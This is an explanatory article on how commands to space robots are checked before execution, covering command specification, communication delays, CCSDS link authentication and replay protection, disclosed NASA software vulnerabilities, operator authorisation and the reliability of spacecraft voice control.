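# How commands to space robots are validated before the robot acts

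## The path from a person's intention to a robot's movement

Space robots are machines that people direct from a distance to do physical work in orbit, inside or outside a spacecraft, or on the surface of another world. Examples include the arms that move equipment outside the International Space Station and the rovers on Mars. An instruction to one of these robots starts as a person's intention and changes form several times before it becomes current in a motor. Each change can introduce an error. *Command Errors*, part of the documentation of an open-source tool for planning spacecraft activities, describes consequences ranging from a missed observation to the permanent loss of the spacecraft. Because a robot may act minutes after an instruction is sent, with nobody able to stop it, mission teams do much of their checking before sending it.

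Even a short command can leave a lot to check. For example, an astronaut on the Moon might tell a rover, "Take the sample box to the lander and keep clear of the power cable." A colleague standing nearby would probably know what to do, but the command is too vague for the rover's software. It doesn't specify a route, or which box to take if there are several. It also doesn't specify how far the rover must stay from the cable, and one engineer might accept ten centimetres while another might want two metres. If the cable lies across the only way to the lander, the command leaves unclear whether the rover may cross it slowly.

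### From the operator to the robot

The operator is the person who gives the robot its task. In the example, the operator stands beside the rover and speaks to it over a short radio link. The operators of a Mars rover work on Earth, and their commands pass through more steps. *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the rover, describes the usual procedure. Human drivers at the control centre study the terrain and the rover's condition, then sketch a route as waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They send the plan through the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large antennas, and the rover executes it. For two drives in December 2025, an AI model chose the waypoints instead.

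Uplink is the transmission of commands to a spacecraft or robot. Telemetry is the data the robot sends back about its condition and surroundings. On earlier Mars rover missions, one team wrote the commands and another assessed the resulting telemetry, according to *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023). On Perseverance, a single robotics group of about 50 people does both jobs for driving, the arm and sampling. The group produces hundreds or thousands of commands for nearly every Martian day.

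A command is one instruction in a form that the robot's software can execute. NASA's *Mars Pathfinder Rover Command Dictionary* (1996) lists the commands of Sojourner, the first rover to drive on Mars. One of them, ABORT SEQUENCE, discards the rest of the stored sequence, turns off all the actuators (the motors and other devices that move things) and produces a status report, but only if it is the first command of a waiting sequence. Anywhere else in that sequence, the rover acknowledges the command and carries on, so a valid command can have no useful effect if an engineer puts it in the wrong place.

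A plan is an ordered set of actions, with times and conditions, meant to reach a goal. Planning software commonly describes an action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before it may start, and its effects, the changes it makes to the state of the world in the planning model. The preconditions of "pick up the box" are that the rover's gripper is empty and the box is within reach. Its effect is that the gripper holds the box. That effect is a precondition of "put the box down at the lander", so the software can work out that the rover must pick up the box first.

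Further layers of software turn the plan into movement. *Activity Planning for Long Duration Space Missions* (Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, 2000) describes an arrangement in which a planner chooses the activities, a sequencer breaks each one into steps that suit the present situation, and a skill manager runs the control loops that drive the hardware. Reports of success or failure travel back up. The group had used this robot software to manage air and crops during a 90-day test with four people in a closed chamber. When someone had to enter the plant chamber to sow or harvest, the planner passed that fact to the sequencer, which suspended oxygen removal and carbon dioxide injection, so an empty chamber was in effect a precondition of both.

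A flight rule is a written limit on what operators may command and in which circumstances. Apollo had a large book of these rules, which *Apollo Experience Report* (Keyser, 1974) describes as agreements among managers, crews, flight controllers and contractors about what to do when something went wrong. It reports that about 80 per cent of the problems that arose in flight already had a documented response. *Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) gives a short rule for the Mars Exploration Rovers, which required a battery charge of at least 40 per cent until day 30 on the surface and at least 20 per cent after that. A computer can check a plan against these numbers, but it cannot check a rule like "keep clear of the power cable" until somebody specifies a distance.

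### Ways of commanding, and the delays that limit them

Operators can command a robot in three ways. In direct remote control, the operator moves a joystick or similar device and the robot copies the movement. In supervised autonomy, the operator chooses a task and the robot works out and performs the movements. The operator can also write a sequence of commands, send it in advance and wait for the results. The choice depends largely on how long a signal takes to reach the robot and return, because direct control works best when the operator sees the result of one movement before making the next. According to *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2017), people cannot tell a delay of up to about half a second from real time.

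A radio signal can travel directly between the ground and low orbit in milliseconds, but an indirect route takes much longer. *System Architecture and Design Considerations for the Humanoid Robot Rollin’ Justin* (Bauer, Köpken and colleagues, 2025) reports a round trip of about 800 milliseconds between the International Space Station and the ground through relay satellites. An earlier experiment used a direct radio link, which was faster but limited each session to 8 to 10 minutes.

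A delay of 0.8 seconds is enough to destabilize force feedback, in which the operator's device pushes back with the force that the robot's hand meets. Because the force arrives late, the operator reacts to a contact that has already changed, and the delay adds energy to the control loop. *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (Dinc, Heidersberger and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a robot hand that buzzes or bounces. Software can correct this by measuring the energy entering and leaving the link and adding just enough damping to absorb the excess. Direct control from the station then becomes practical, and operators can combine it with supervised autonomy. In an experiment reported in ESA's *Training robots from space* (2025), an astronaut used both methods to have two robots in Germany fetch sample containers and deliver them to a lander.

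A signal travelling at the speed of light takes about 2.56 seconds to reach the Moon and return, according to *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which concludes that such a delay favours supervised autonomy over continuous joystick control. Ground equipment adds to the delay. Trimble (2017), in *Key Differences in Operating a Rover on the Moon vs. Mars*, puts the total at 6 to more than 40 seconds, notes that it is not always predictable, and rules out joystick driving from Earth.

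Later tests suggest that this is too strong. In *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies* (2025), Litaker, Beaton and colleagues had people drive a simulated lunar rover with delays of 0 and 4 seconds in one study and 6 and 8 seconds in another. Everyone completed the planned routes. With a delay, they drove more slowly, braked more often and reported a significantly higher workload. In the second study, they came to favour cruising at about 1 to 1.5 kilometres per hour. But the simulated link never dropped out, and a steady 8-second delay is presumably easier to get used to than one that varies and can reach 40 seconds. Direct driving on the Moon looks possible if the link is good, though it would be slow and tiring.

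Mission designers have looked for something less demanding. For VIPER, a rover meant to explore near the lunar south pole, NASA expected a delay of 6 to 10 seconds and planned to drive from waypoint to waypoint, step by step, without uploading a long sequence. Dinc and colleagues rely more on the robot. Theirs learns each step of an assembly job from five human demonstrations and performs it over a link with an artificial round trip of 3 seconds, while the operator watches and can cut in at any moment. The software blends two velocities:

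v = (1 − α) · v_learned + α · v_operator

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the operator moves the input device faster. If the operator does nothing, α stays near zero and the robot follows the learned motion. A firm hand movement gives the operator full control.

Operators on Earth cannot control a robot on Mars in real time. At the average distance of 225 million kilometres that JPL gives, light takes about 25 minutes for the round trip, and Trimble puts the range at roughly 14 to 40 minutes as the planets move. Operators therefore send sequences of commands. *Command Errors* explains that a traditional command file fixes the time of each action and allows for the worst case, so the spacecraft often finishes early and sits idle. Software on the robot can recover some of that time. Perseverance receives its plan in advance, but Verma and colleagues report that by October 2022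 it had assessed the terrain for itself over 88 per cent of the distance it had driven. A sequence can thus contain tasks whose movements the robot works out on the spot, which is a form of supervised autonomy with a long delay between robot and supervisor.

The longer the communication delay, the more the mission team has to decide before the robot starts. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asks designers to specify who may approve or cancel an action, and what the robot may do by itself when help from the ground would come too late.

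### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a plan satisfies a stated specification, whether or not that specification captures the operator's intention. Validation means checking that the plan does what the operator intended. People often use the two words loosely, but a plan can pass one check and fail the other.

Suppose an engineer specifies that the rover's errand must end with a sample box within one metre of the lander, and that no wheel may come within half a metre of the cable's mapped position on the way. The planner picks the nearest box, routes the rover round the cable with sixty centimetres of clearance and sets the box down beside the lander. The plan meets every condition, so verification succeeds. But the box is empty, and the samples are still where the astronaut left them. A stricter proof would not have helped, because the mistake was in the specification.

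*Command Errors* counts this kind of failure as a command error, along with commands that the spacecraft rejects. Ground software can easily check that a command exists, that it has the right number of arguments, that their values are within the permitted range and that the mission has approved the command for use. No fixed set of such checks can show that a file does what its author intended. To establish that, the author usually has to run the commands somewhere an error would do little harm and judge the outcome. This is harder when the robot is more autonomous, because the author then needs to see a representative range of what it might decide to do.

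### Six questions before the robot moves

Kingston (2017), in *Commanding and Planning for Robots in Space Operations*, sketches how an operator might work with a robot that looks after an unoccupied habitat. The operator sets constraints and requests a plan, the software displays the proposed motion, and the operator approves it or refines it. If something goes wrong during execution, the robot falls back on a prepared way to recover safely. Add the need to know who is giving the orders, and the process comes down to six questions:

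1. Who sent the command? This takes authentication, which is proof that the command comes from a permitted sender and that nobody altered it on the way, and authorisation, the rule that says which authenticated sender may give which command.
2. What did the operator mean? For the rover, this is where someone has to settle the box, the route and the distance.
3. Do the rules allow it?
4. Does the plan work in simulation?
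5. Does a person approve it?
6. Does it still fit at the moment the robot acts?

Even a careful team working on familiar ground can get the last question wrong. In September 2022 Perseverance set out on a 200-metre drive across sand and stopped after 20 metres because its wheels were slipping by 65.5 per cent, above the planners' limit of 60 per cent. At that level, about two-thirds of the wheels' turning produced no forward movement. The team was surprised, Verma and colleagues write, because the rover had crossed the same spot four months earlier with much less slip. It took two more attempts, with higher limits, to get over the sand ripple.

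## Proving who sent the command

The receiver on a space robot picks up any signal with the right frequency and format, whoever transmits it. Authentication lets the robot act on its own operators' commands and ignore the rest. According to NASA's *Space System Protection Standard* (2022), incidents on the command links of civil missions showed that interference could affect safe operation. NASA also experimented on spacecraft at the end of their missions and found that those without encryption or authentication were particularly susceptible.

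Space agencies agree on common data formats through the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS). Before the committee published a standard for protecting radio links in 2015, each mission that wanted authenticated commands had to invent its own method. CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024) explains the standard's second edition, which dates from July 2022. An older edition is also still current as an international standard, ISO's *Space data and information transfer systems* (2016).

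### How a robot checks a command

Commands travel in frames, which are packages of data whose header identifies the spacecraft and the channel. Before the control centre can send a protected frame, both ends need a security association, a shared record of the algorithm, the secret key, the channels it covers and the current message count. The association works in one direction only, from a fixed sender to a fixed receiver.

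The ground and the spacecraft both hold these terms in advance, and each frame carries a 16-bit number that identifies the association it uses. Two computers on the internet usually negotiate such terms when they connect. CCSDS rules that out for spacecraft because contacts can be short, signals take time to arrive and onboard computers have little power to spare. Ground operators also want to keep full authority over the spacecraft.

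The protocol then works as follows:

1. The control centre adds the association's number and the next sequence number to the frame.
2. It runs the frame and the secret key through an algorithm. The result is a message authentication code, a string of bits that depends on the key and on every protected bit of the frame.
3. It attaches the code and transmits the frame.
4. The robot looks for ordinary transmission errors, finds the right association and computes its own code from the frame as it arrived.
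5. The robot compares the two codes and checks the sequence number. It passes the command on only if both tests succeed.

Suppose a control centre tells the lunar rover to drive 2 metres, and an attacker changes the 2 to 20 on the way. The code the rover computes no longer matches the one in the frame, and the attacker cannot work out the correct code without the key. The attacker can still read the command, because the recommended settings authenticate commands but do not encrypt them.

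Only the control centre and the spacecraft hold the key. The ground station between them may belong to another agency, so the header stays readable to let the station route the frame.

### How long the code has to be

An attacker without the key can still guess. CCSDS calculates the minimum length of the code in bits, *t*, like this:

t ≥ log₂(N / p)

Here N is the number of guesses the attacker can make, and p is the highest acceptable chance that one of them succeeds. CCSDS assumes that the attacker sends 64 commands a second for 48 hours, the longest it expects a key to stay in use, for a total of 11,059,200 guesses. It sets p to the chance that the robot accepts a command damaged by radio noise, so that a successful forgery is no more likely than that error. The formula gives a length between 78 and 118 bits, depending on how noisy the link is, and CCSDS recommends 128. At that length,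 the attacker's chance of success over the full 48 hours is about 3 in 10³².

A cash machine can use a much shorter secret because it blocks the card after a few wrong attempts. CCSDS rejects this method for spacecraft because anybody could then lock out the real operators by sending invalid commands.

The key has to be longer than the code, because an attacker who has overheard one command can search for the key on their own computer without sending anything. CCSDS first recommended 128 bits and later raised this to 256 because of quantum computers. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, halves the exponent in the number of trials, so a search through 2²⁵⁶ keys would take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

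The protection is cheap to transmit. With the recommended settings, the association number, sequence number and code add 22 bytes to each frame.

### Replayed and late commands

A recording of a genuine command carries a valid code, so without a further check, somebody could record "drive forward two metres" on Monday and make the rover do it again on Tuesday. The sequence number prevents this. The code also covers the number, so an attacker cannot change it without invalidating the code.

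CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2021), a draft of the current edition, requires the sender to number each frame one higher than the last. The receiver stores the number of the last valid frame and accepts only frames with a higher number. It also discards any frame whose number differs from the expected one by more than a fixed amount, called the acceptance window.

Suppose the rover has stored 1041 and has a window of 50. Three different frames would fare as follows:

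| Number received | What the rover does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1042 | Accepts the frame and stores 1042 | It is the next number in order |
| 1035 | Rejects the frame and keeps 1041 | The number is lower than the stored one, so the frame is a replay or a late arrival |
| 1100 | Discards the frame and keeps 1041 | The number is too far ahead |

The rover rejects number 1035, even though it is within 50 of the stored number, because the count can only go up. Only someone with the key can produce a valid frame numbered 1100, so the upper limit presumably limits the damage from faults at the sending end rather than from forged commands. If a software error made the control centre jump to number four billion and the rover accepted it, the rover would then reject every ordinary command.

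The window must be wide enough to cover the gaps operators expect in radio contact. If the rover misses 60 frames while it is behind a hill, the next genuine command falls outside the window and the rover discards it.

Noise can also trigger a false security alarm. Many links resend lost frames automatically, but operators can mark urgent frames to bypass this system. According to CCSDS, if operators mix the two kinds on one channel, the spacecraft may miss an ordinary frame, accept a later urgent one, and then reject the resent frame and report a security failure because the frame's number is now too low. CCSDS generally advises operators not to send urgent frames while ordinary ones are still waiting for acceptance.

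A count also doesn't show when a command was sent. If a relay holds command 1042 for an hour and sends it on before anything newer arrives, the rover will accept it. The command is authentic and in the right order, but an astronaut may have since walked into the rover's path. A time stamp could reveal the delay, but CCSDS prefers a counter. The rover therefore needs a separate check on whether a command is still current.

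The protocol cannot stop someone from jamming the link, and it does not protect the resending system's control messages. An attacker could forge these messages to interrupt commanding for a while. CCSDS accepts this risk because the real operator can reset the system.

### Getting back in after a failure

Authentication can also lock out a spacecraft's own operators. If the spacecraft is tumbling and its transmitter is dead, they may be unable to tell which sequence number it expects. Radiation may also have corrupted the stored keys. For such cases, CCSDS recommends a recovery association with its own keys, stored in memory that neither a power loss nor an operator's mistake can erase. Operators should never use it for routine work.

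Some projects ask for a simpler way to regain contact, a "clear mode" that turns the security checks off. CCSDS advises against it for security reasons, but accepts that a civilian mission might reasonably worry more about losing contact with its spacecraft than about forged commands. In such a mission, the spacecraft's fault-handling software may switch to clear mode. The robot would then accept commands from anyone, including an attacker who caused the fault or waited for it to happen.

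NASA is stricter, requiring missions that encrypt their main command link to use at least authentication on any backup link. A recovery association meets this requirement.

### What NASA requires

NASA's first requirement is that missions encrypt the whole command stack, the chain from the operations centre to the point where the spacecraft carries out the command. The encryption must meet at least Level 1 of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment and software. A mission may use a different method for each part of the chain.

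Read literally, this requirement calls only for encryption. The advice to add authentication appears in the accompanying guidance, which is not binding. This is a weakness because encryption hides a command's contents but does not stop an attacker from substituting other data. CCSDS warns that encryption alone can give a false sense of security. Mission planners who want to know who sent a command should treat NASA's guidance as a requirement.

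Missions can adapt the rules if the responsible NASA authority approves. Some lower-priority missions without propulsion may authenticate without encrypting. Deep-space missions may limit the controls on the radio link if encryption or authentication would be a significant burden and the threat to the link is low. NASA defines deep space as anything more than 2 million kilometres from Earth, so a Mars rover qualifies but a rover on the Moon, about 384,000 kilometres away, does not. The exception makes some sense because few people have an antenna that can reach Mars. But it covers only the radio link, and an intruder in the control centre could use the mission's own antenna.

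Under two other pieces of guidance, crewed missions should protect communications inside vehicles and suits, and all missions should protect the integrity of the process that generates commands. The radio link from the suit to the rover seems to fall under the encryption requirement, because NASA's definition of a command link includes transmitters in space. Only guidance covers the connection between the astronaut's microphone and the suit's radio.

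### Flaws in the software that does the checking

A sound protocol still needs correct software. CryptoLib is NASA's open-source implementation of the CCSDS protocol for spacecraft that run the agency's reusable flight software. In 2025, researchers disclosed several serious flaws in it. Those described here were mistakes in the surrounding software and did not break the encryption or the authentication code.

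Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-17970 · Nasa · Nasa Cryptolib* (2025) reports an authentication flaw in CryptoLib, which did not check whether a security association was operational before using it. An attacker with network access and low-level privileges could exploit the flaw to bypass the protocol. It scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity and was fixed in version 1.3.2.

Another flaw was a memory error in the code that protects outgoing commands. Tenable's *CVE-2025-30356* (2025) lists its severity as 9.3 on the newest scoring scale and 8.1 on the previous one. OSV's *CVE-2025-30356* traces the error to an incomplete fix for a related problem with the frame length, where the new check still let some bad values through.

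The flaw that attracted the most attention was less severe. NVD's *CVE-2025-59534 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes login code that passed text to the operating system without checking it. AISLE, the security company that found the flaw, gives its history in *Command Injection in NASA CryptoLib (CVE-2025-59534)*. The code had been in CryptoLib for three years when AISLE reported it on 19 September 2025. The maintainer proposed a repair the same day, and version 1.4.2 came out on 22 September.

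The press headline *NASA spacecraft were vulnerable to hacking for 3 years and nobody knew* goes further than the evidence. AISLE scored the flaw at 7.3 because an attacker would already need access to the computer, some privileges on it and an action by another user. AISLE sells the tool that found the flaw, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

Version 1.4.2 also added a missing length check to the code that updates keys. Without the check, a remote attacker could corrupt memory, according to NVD. Version 1.4.3 fixed one of the problems found later, in the code that communicates with a key server. *CVE-2026-22026* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives that problem a severity score of 8.2. A fix only helps missions that install it, which for a spacecraft in flight means uploading new software over the same link.

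An attacker may be able to send commands through the ground software without touching the link. Expert Insights' *NASA Ground-Control Software Flaw Could Allow Unauthorized Spacecraft Commands* (2026) describes a flaw in AIT-GUI, a browser-based console from JPL that engineers use to command spacecraft and instruments. If a mission left the console exposed, someone could send commands to anything connected to it without logging in. Mitchell (2026) explains in *NASA lab console flaw allows unauthorised commands* that the functions for changing the system's state had neither authentication nor authorisation. Version 2.5.2 fixed the flaw, which had a severity score of 9.4.

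If equipment attaches a valid code to every command after it leaves the console, the spacecraft cannot distinguish a command entered by an intruder at the console from one entered by an engineer. NASA's guidance therefore covers how commands are generated as well as how they are transmitted.

### Who may command which robot

A valid code shows that the sender had the key, but not which commands the sender is authorised to give. CCSDS considered adding access control to its protocol and left it out, so a mission has to enforce authorisation with other software.

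The authentication code does not identify the person who sent a command, because everyone at a control centre might be using the same key. The robot has that key too, so a recorded frame cannot prove whether the control centre or the robot produced it. An investigator needs the control centre's login records to find out who ordered a movement.

Keys can do part of the work of authorisation. A security association covers only the channels listed in it. If the rover takes driving commands on one channel and camera commands on another, the camera team's key is useless for driving. Finer rules need a table of permissions. For the errand with the sample box, it might look like this:

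| Sender | Stop the rover | Drive or use the gripper | Change software or keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronaut beside the rover | Always | While in control | Never |
| Crew in the lander | Always | While in control | Never |
| Control centre on Earth | Always | While in control | Yes |

In this arrangement only one sender controls the rover at a time, but anyone on the list can stop it. An unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a missed one, though mission planners would want an exception for places where stopping is dangerous, such as a steep slope.

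The astronaut and the control centre need separate security associations, because a shared one has only one frame count. If both sent a frame numbered 1042, the rover would accept the first and reject the second as a replay. With separate associations, each sender has its own count, but neither count shows who is currently in control.

A command can arrive with a valid code and the right sequence number after its sender has handed over control. Suppose the control centre sends "drive forward" and, while the command is still on its way, an astronaut takes control two seconds later and steps in front of the rover. If the rover checks only the code and the number, it will start to move when the command arrives. Given the delays in driving a lunar rover from Earth, this could easily happen.

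A standard technique for systems of many computers would work here. The rover numbers each handover, and every command has to carry the current handover number. If the control centre had command under number 7 and the astronaut takes over under number 8, the rover refuses any movement command marked 7. It should apply the same test to commands already in its memory, because a sequence stored before the handover may be due to start after it.

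Mission planners also have to decide what happens when the person in control goes silent. An astronaut whose radio has failed cannot release control of the rover, so control could lapse after a set time, with the rover stopped until another sender takes over. If that time is too short, a brief dropout could take control away from an astronaut standing next to the rover, but a long wait could leave nobody able to move a rover that is blocking the way back to the lander.

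### When the operator speaks

The astronaut in the example gives the command by voice, so the system could try to verify the speaker from the voice itself. Speaker recognition software builds a numerical profile of a person's voice from sample recordings. It then scores how similar each new utterance is to the profile and accepts the speaker if the score is above a threshold.

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. Suppose a threshold wrongly refuses 1 in 50 genuine commands and wrongly accepts 1 in 100 of an impostor's. An astronaut who gives 200 commands on a moonwalk would be refused about four times, and an impostor who could keep trying would succeed after about 100 attempts on average. A stricter threshold keeps out more impostors but also refuses the astronaut more often.

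A spacesuit makes it harder for software to recognize an astronaut's voice. The helmet, fans, heavy breathing and radio can all make the voice sound different from the sample recordings. Fear or exertion can change it too, so the software may be most likely to reject the astronaut's commands in an emergency.

NASA has also released many hours of astronauts' radio conversations, which attackers could use to clone their voices. Voice-cloning software can use a short recording to produce sentences that the person never said. Speaker recognition is therefore a poor way to keep attackers out, though it could still help identify which of two crew members is talking on a shared channel, where nobody is trying to deceive the rover.

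A key in the suit's radio is much stronger. The radio adds an authentication code to everything it sends, and the rover checks that code as it would for a command from Earth. The CCSDS protocol may not be available for this, because the CCSDS draft excludes links that use Proximity-1, the committee's own format for short-range radio. A suit and rover using that format would need to protect the message another way.

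The key identifies the suit, so the mission also needs a record of who is wearing it. The astronaut could log in with a badge or a code before going outside, when typing is easy, and the rover would treat commands from that suit as coming from that person until the end of the moonwalk. The same approach works for a tablet or a control panel in the lander, as long as people log out when they leave.

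Even then, authentication proves only that the words came through the right suit. The microphone could pick up a colleague's voice from the helmet speaker, and the radio would authenticate those words too. A button that the astronaut holds down while speaking to the rover would prevent most such accidents.

For riskier commands, the rover could require a second factor, a separate piece of evidence of who is speaking. It might show a random three-digit number on the suit's wrist display and wait for the astronaut to read it aloud. An old recording would contain the wrong number, and someone using a cloned voice would need to see the display. This check takes a few seconds, so it would suit "drive across the cable" but not "stop".

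The rover can receive the wrong command even when authentication works perfectly. Speech software misrecognises words, and people sometimes send commands they should not. If the astronaut says "sample box" and the suit's software recognises this as "sample bag", the radio will attach a valid code to the command to fetch the bag.

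## Turning speech into a command

Before the suit's radio sends a command, the speech software has to identify it from the astronaut's voice and recognise when it may have failed to do so. NASA's *Challenges of Implementing Speech Control in a Spacecraft System* outlines the steps in a demonstration on the International Space Station. The software recognises the speech, converts it to a command, accepts or rejects the command, starts it if accepted and reports back to the speaker.

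### From sound to a permitted command

The microphone turns the sound into an electrical signal, which a converter measures thousands of times a second. The software cuts this recording into short slices and estimates which speech sound, or phoneme, each slice contains. English has about 40 phonemes. A search then joins the estimates into possible phrases, or candidate transcripts, and gives each one a confidence score.

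Many recognisers combine two kinds of evidence:

P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The left side is the probability that the astronaut said these words, given the recording. On the right, the first factor measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second measures how likely the astronaut was to say them, before considering the recording.

Suppose a fan drowns out the end of "sample box". The software scores how well the remaining sound fits each word, giving "bag" 0.5 and "box" 0.4. But astronauts on this mission ask for boxes nine times as often as bags, so the software gives "box" a prior probability of 0.9 and "bag" 0.1. Multiplying each score by its prior gives 0.36 for "box" and 0.05 for "bag", which makes "box" about 88 per cent likely.

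Expectations like these can help a lot. *Evaluation of approaches for the recognition of semantically similar voice-commands* (Kolb and Schiffner, 2023) cites work on air traffic control in which predicting the likely commands cut recognition errors by 30 to 50 per cent. But they also make the system more likely to mishear an astronaut who really does want the bag. Unusual commands are the hardest to recognise, and an emergency may require one.

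Next, the software compares the best transcript with a permitted vocabulary, the list of commands the robot accepts. "Take the sample socks to the lander" matches nothing on the rover's list, so the software rejects it. "Take the sample bag to the lander" passes if the rover can carry bags, even if the operator said something else.

The last step before acceptance can be a read-back, in which the system repeats what it has recognised, aloud or on a display, and waits for the operator to confirm or correct it.

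### Voice control on the Space Shuttle

Astronauts first controlled a spacecraft system by voice in October 1990, when they operated the Shuttle's television cameras on mission STS-41. Salazar's *STS-41 Voice Command System Flight Experiment Report* identifies the astronauts as Bill Shepherd and Bruce Melnick.

Salazar's *Development Considerations for Implementing a Voice-Controlled Spacecraft System* describes a speaker-dependent recogniser, which compared each word with templates the same astronaut had recorded earlier. Twenty-three command words performed the same functions as switches on the camera panel. Another command, "stow cameras", moved all four cameras in the payload bay to their storage positions.

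The vocabulary had a branching structure. A word such as "configure" opened a small group of commands, and the recogniser then matched speech only against those. This gave it fewer words to confuse, but the astronauts had to remember where they were in the structure, with little help from the one-line display.

Templates made on the ground were less accurate in orbit, by about 10 per cent for one astronaut and about 30 per cent for the other. Salazar attributes the drop partly to the headset microphone and the conditions in the cabin. Salazar's later paper, *Human Systems Integration Approach in Implementing Voice-Control of Future Spacecraft Systems*, gives a drop of about 10 per cent for both, so the larger figure is uncertain. Two astronauts are also too few to show how much accuracy a typical crew would lose.

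The astronauts then recorded new templates on board, repeating a word whenever a call from mission control spoiled the recording. The recogniser's average accuracy rose to 97 per cent, which suggests that a recogniser should be trained on speech recorded where people will use it. The improvement does not show that weightlessness had changed the astronauts' voices, because no speech samples were kept.

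A second experiment flew on STS-78 in 1996. Its speaker-independent recogniser needed no templates from a particular user, and it adapted to each astronaut's voice over time. For every command, it produced the three most likely words, each with a confidence score. If the result was doubtful, it prompted the astronaut for a yes-or-no answer about what they had said.

The recogniser's accuracy averaged 90 per cent over the 16-day mission. The figure on STS-41 was 97 per cent, but it came from a different recogniser just after retraining. Loud messages from the ground and echoes in the cockpit confused the newer system. This time the equipment recorded speech, and the pitch of one astronaut's voice changed much more than the other's. That astronaut had trouble with the recogniser on day 16, possibly because of the change in pitch.

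The yes-or-no question is the closest thing to a read-back in these two experiments, and the astronauts disliked it. It interrupted them while they were pointing a camera, and Salazar advises against using it for such work. It appeared only when the recogniser had low confidence in its interpretation, so a command misheard with high confidence was sent to the cameras without confirmation.

Speech also worked poorly for steering. One astronaut tried to use voice commands to keep a camera pointed at a place on Earth, found it difficult and went back to the switch panel. The panel was still available because the engineers had connected the voice system so that the switches would still work if it failed.

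Both crews liked commands such as "stow cameras", which replaced a series of switch movements with one phrase. But they could not see a command's progress or pause it, and the camera mounts were too imprecise to stop in exactly the same position each time. A command to carry a sample box across the Moon would also trigger many movements, so the rover would need to report its progress and obey "stop" at any point.

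### Similar words, noise and accents

Kolb and Schiffner, of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), wanted to know whether astronauts could drive a surface vehicle by voice. They tested DeepSpeech 0.6, an open-source recogniser from 2019, on phrases chosen to make it fail. Forty-nine people recorded phrases through a website. Some were ordinary commands such as "left" and "turn right", and others only sounded similar to commands, such as "write", "fright" and "bad word" (similar to "backward").

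DeepSpeech transcribed 31.1 per cent of the recordings exactly. The marking was strict and counted "right hander" as an error for "right-hander", but even the four plain commands "left", "right", "forward" and "backward" were transcribed correctly only 51.2 per cent of the time. DeepSpeech never transcribed "write" correctly and sometimes produced "right", which a rover could obey. It transcribed "Don't go left" correctly in only 3 of 20 recordings, and losing the "don't" from that phrase would reverse the command.

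Kolb and Schiffner concluded that this model was unsuitable where accuracy mattered. Recognisers have improved greatly since 2019, so the percentages are out of date. They can still confuse "write" with "right", because the two words sound identical and only context can separate them. Kolb and Schiffner suggest using a special word to announce a command, which would also stop the rover from reacting to "we left the base". The Shuttle system already did something similar, listening for commands only after an astronaut said "voice command" and then "activate" within two seconds.

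Noise makes speech harder to recognize. According to Salazar, recognition works well when speech is more than 25 decibels louder than the background, as in an office. Spacecraft noise can reach 80 to 85 decibels, so the voice would have to reach at least 105 decibels at the microphone. People also raise their voices in noise, which changes how they sound and can overload the microphone. A spacesuit adds strong echoes.

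Software can remove some of the noise, but it may not help everyone equally. In 2005, engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center used two microphones and a program that separated speech from background sound. In 80 decibels of noise, the program clearly improved recognition for men but made it worse for women. Salazar suggests that the recogniser itself may have been tuned to male voices.

Age may also have affected accuracy in the DLR test. Kolb and Schiffner report no notable bias, but DeepSpeech correctly transcribed 39 per cent of recordings from speakers aged 18 to 21 and 9 per cent from those aged 58 to 61. The older group supplied only 53 usable recordings, perhaps from one or two people, so a poor microphone or a strong accent could explain the difference. The survey asked for each speaker's first language, but the results compare only age and gender, so they show little about the effect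 of accents, which matter for an international crew speaking English.

Salazar lists accents, noise and the speaker's condition among the unsolved problems in speech recognition, and warns that vendors advertise high accuracy without explaining the test conditions. His assessment predates today's speech models, but a good score in a quiet room is still weak evidence that a system will work on a moonwalk. Mission planners would need results from tests in the actual suit, with its fans running and each crew member speaking after hard physical work.

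Future users expect voice assistants to be highly reliable. For *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*, Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson interviewed three astronauts and 12 spaceflight experts. One engineer called the earlier voice systems consistently terrible, and another wanted equipment that works ten times out of ten. An instructor would first give voice assistants a supporting role and keep them out of moonwalks until their answers were reliable.

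### A spoken command between two robots

In July 2025, Takuya Onishi, an astronaut with the Japanese space agency JAXA, used one robot on the International Space Station to give spoken commands to another. He spoke to CIMON, a ball-shaped assistant developed for the German Space Agency, and CIMON passed his commands to Int-Ball2, a free-flying Japanese camera in another part of the station. The demonstration was called ICHIBAN, Japanese for "the first", and JAXA announced its success on 31 July in *World's First Successful Collaboration Between Different Types of Robots* (2025).

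ActuIA's *Mission ICHIBAN* gives the route of a command:

1. Onishi, in the European Columbus module, spoke an instruction to CIMON.
2. CIMON sent it to an AI server on the ground.
3. The server analysed what Onishi wanted and produced a command.
4. The command travelled back through the station's network to CIMON, which forwarded it to Int-Ball2 in the Japanese Kibo module.
5. Int-Ball2 carried out the command and sent pictures to CIMON's screen.

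Onishi used this arrangement to find hidden objects, including a Rubik's Cube, a hammer and an older Int-Ball. The pictures showed him where the camera had gone, but they arrived after the movement, so he could use them to correct a wrong command but not to prevent one. Checking afterwards is reasonable when a camera is only searching for hidden objects.

IBM supplied the language software, and its *German, Japanese Space Agencies Achieve Robotics Milestone Aboard International Space Station* (2025) describes more safeguards, including a secure connection between the robots and support from a control room in Switzerland. IBM also says that the experiment met the station's safety standards. CIMON was designed to pass on commands "where feasible", which implies that it could hold some back, but IBM does not explain how CIMON decided.

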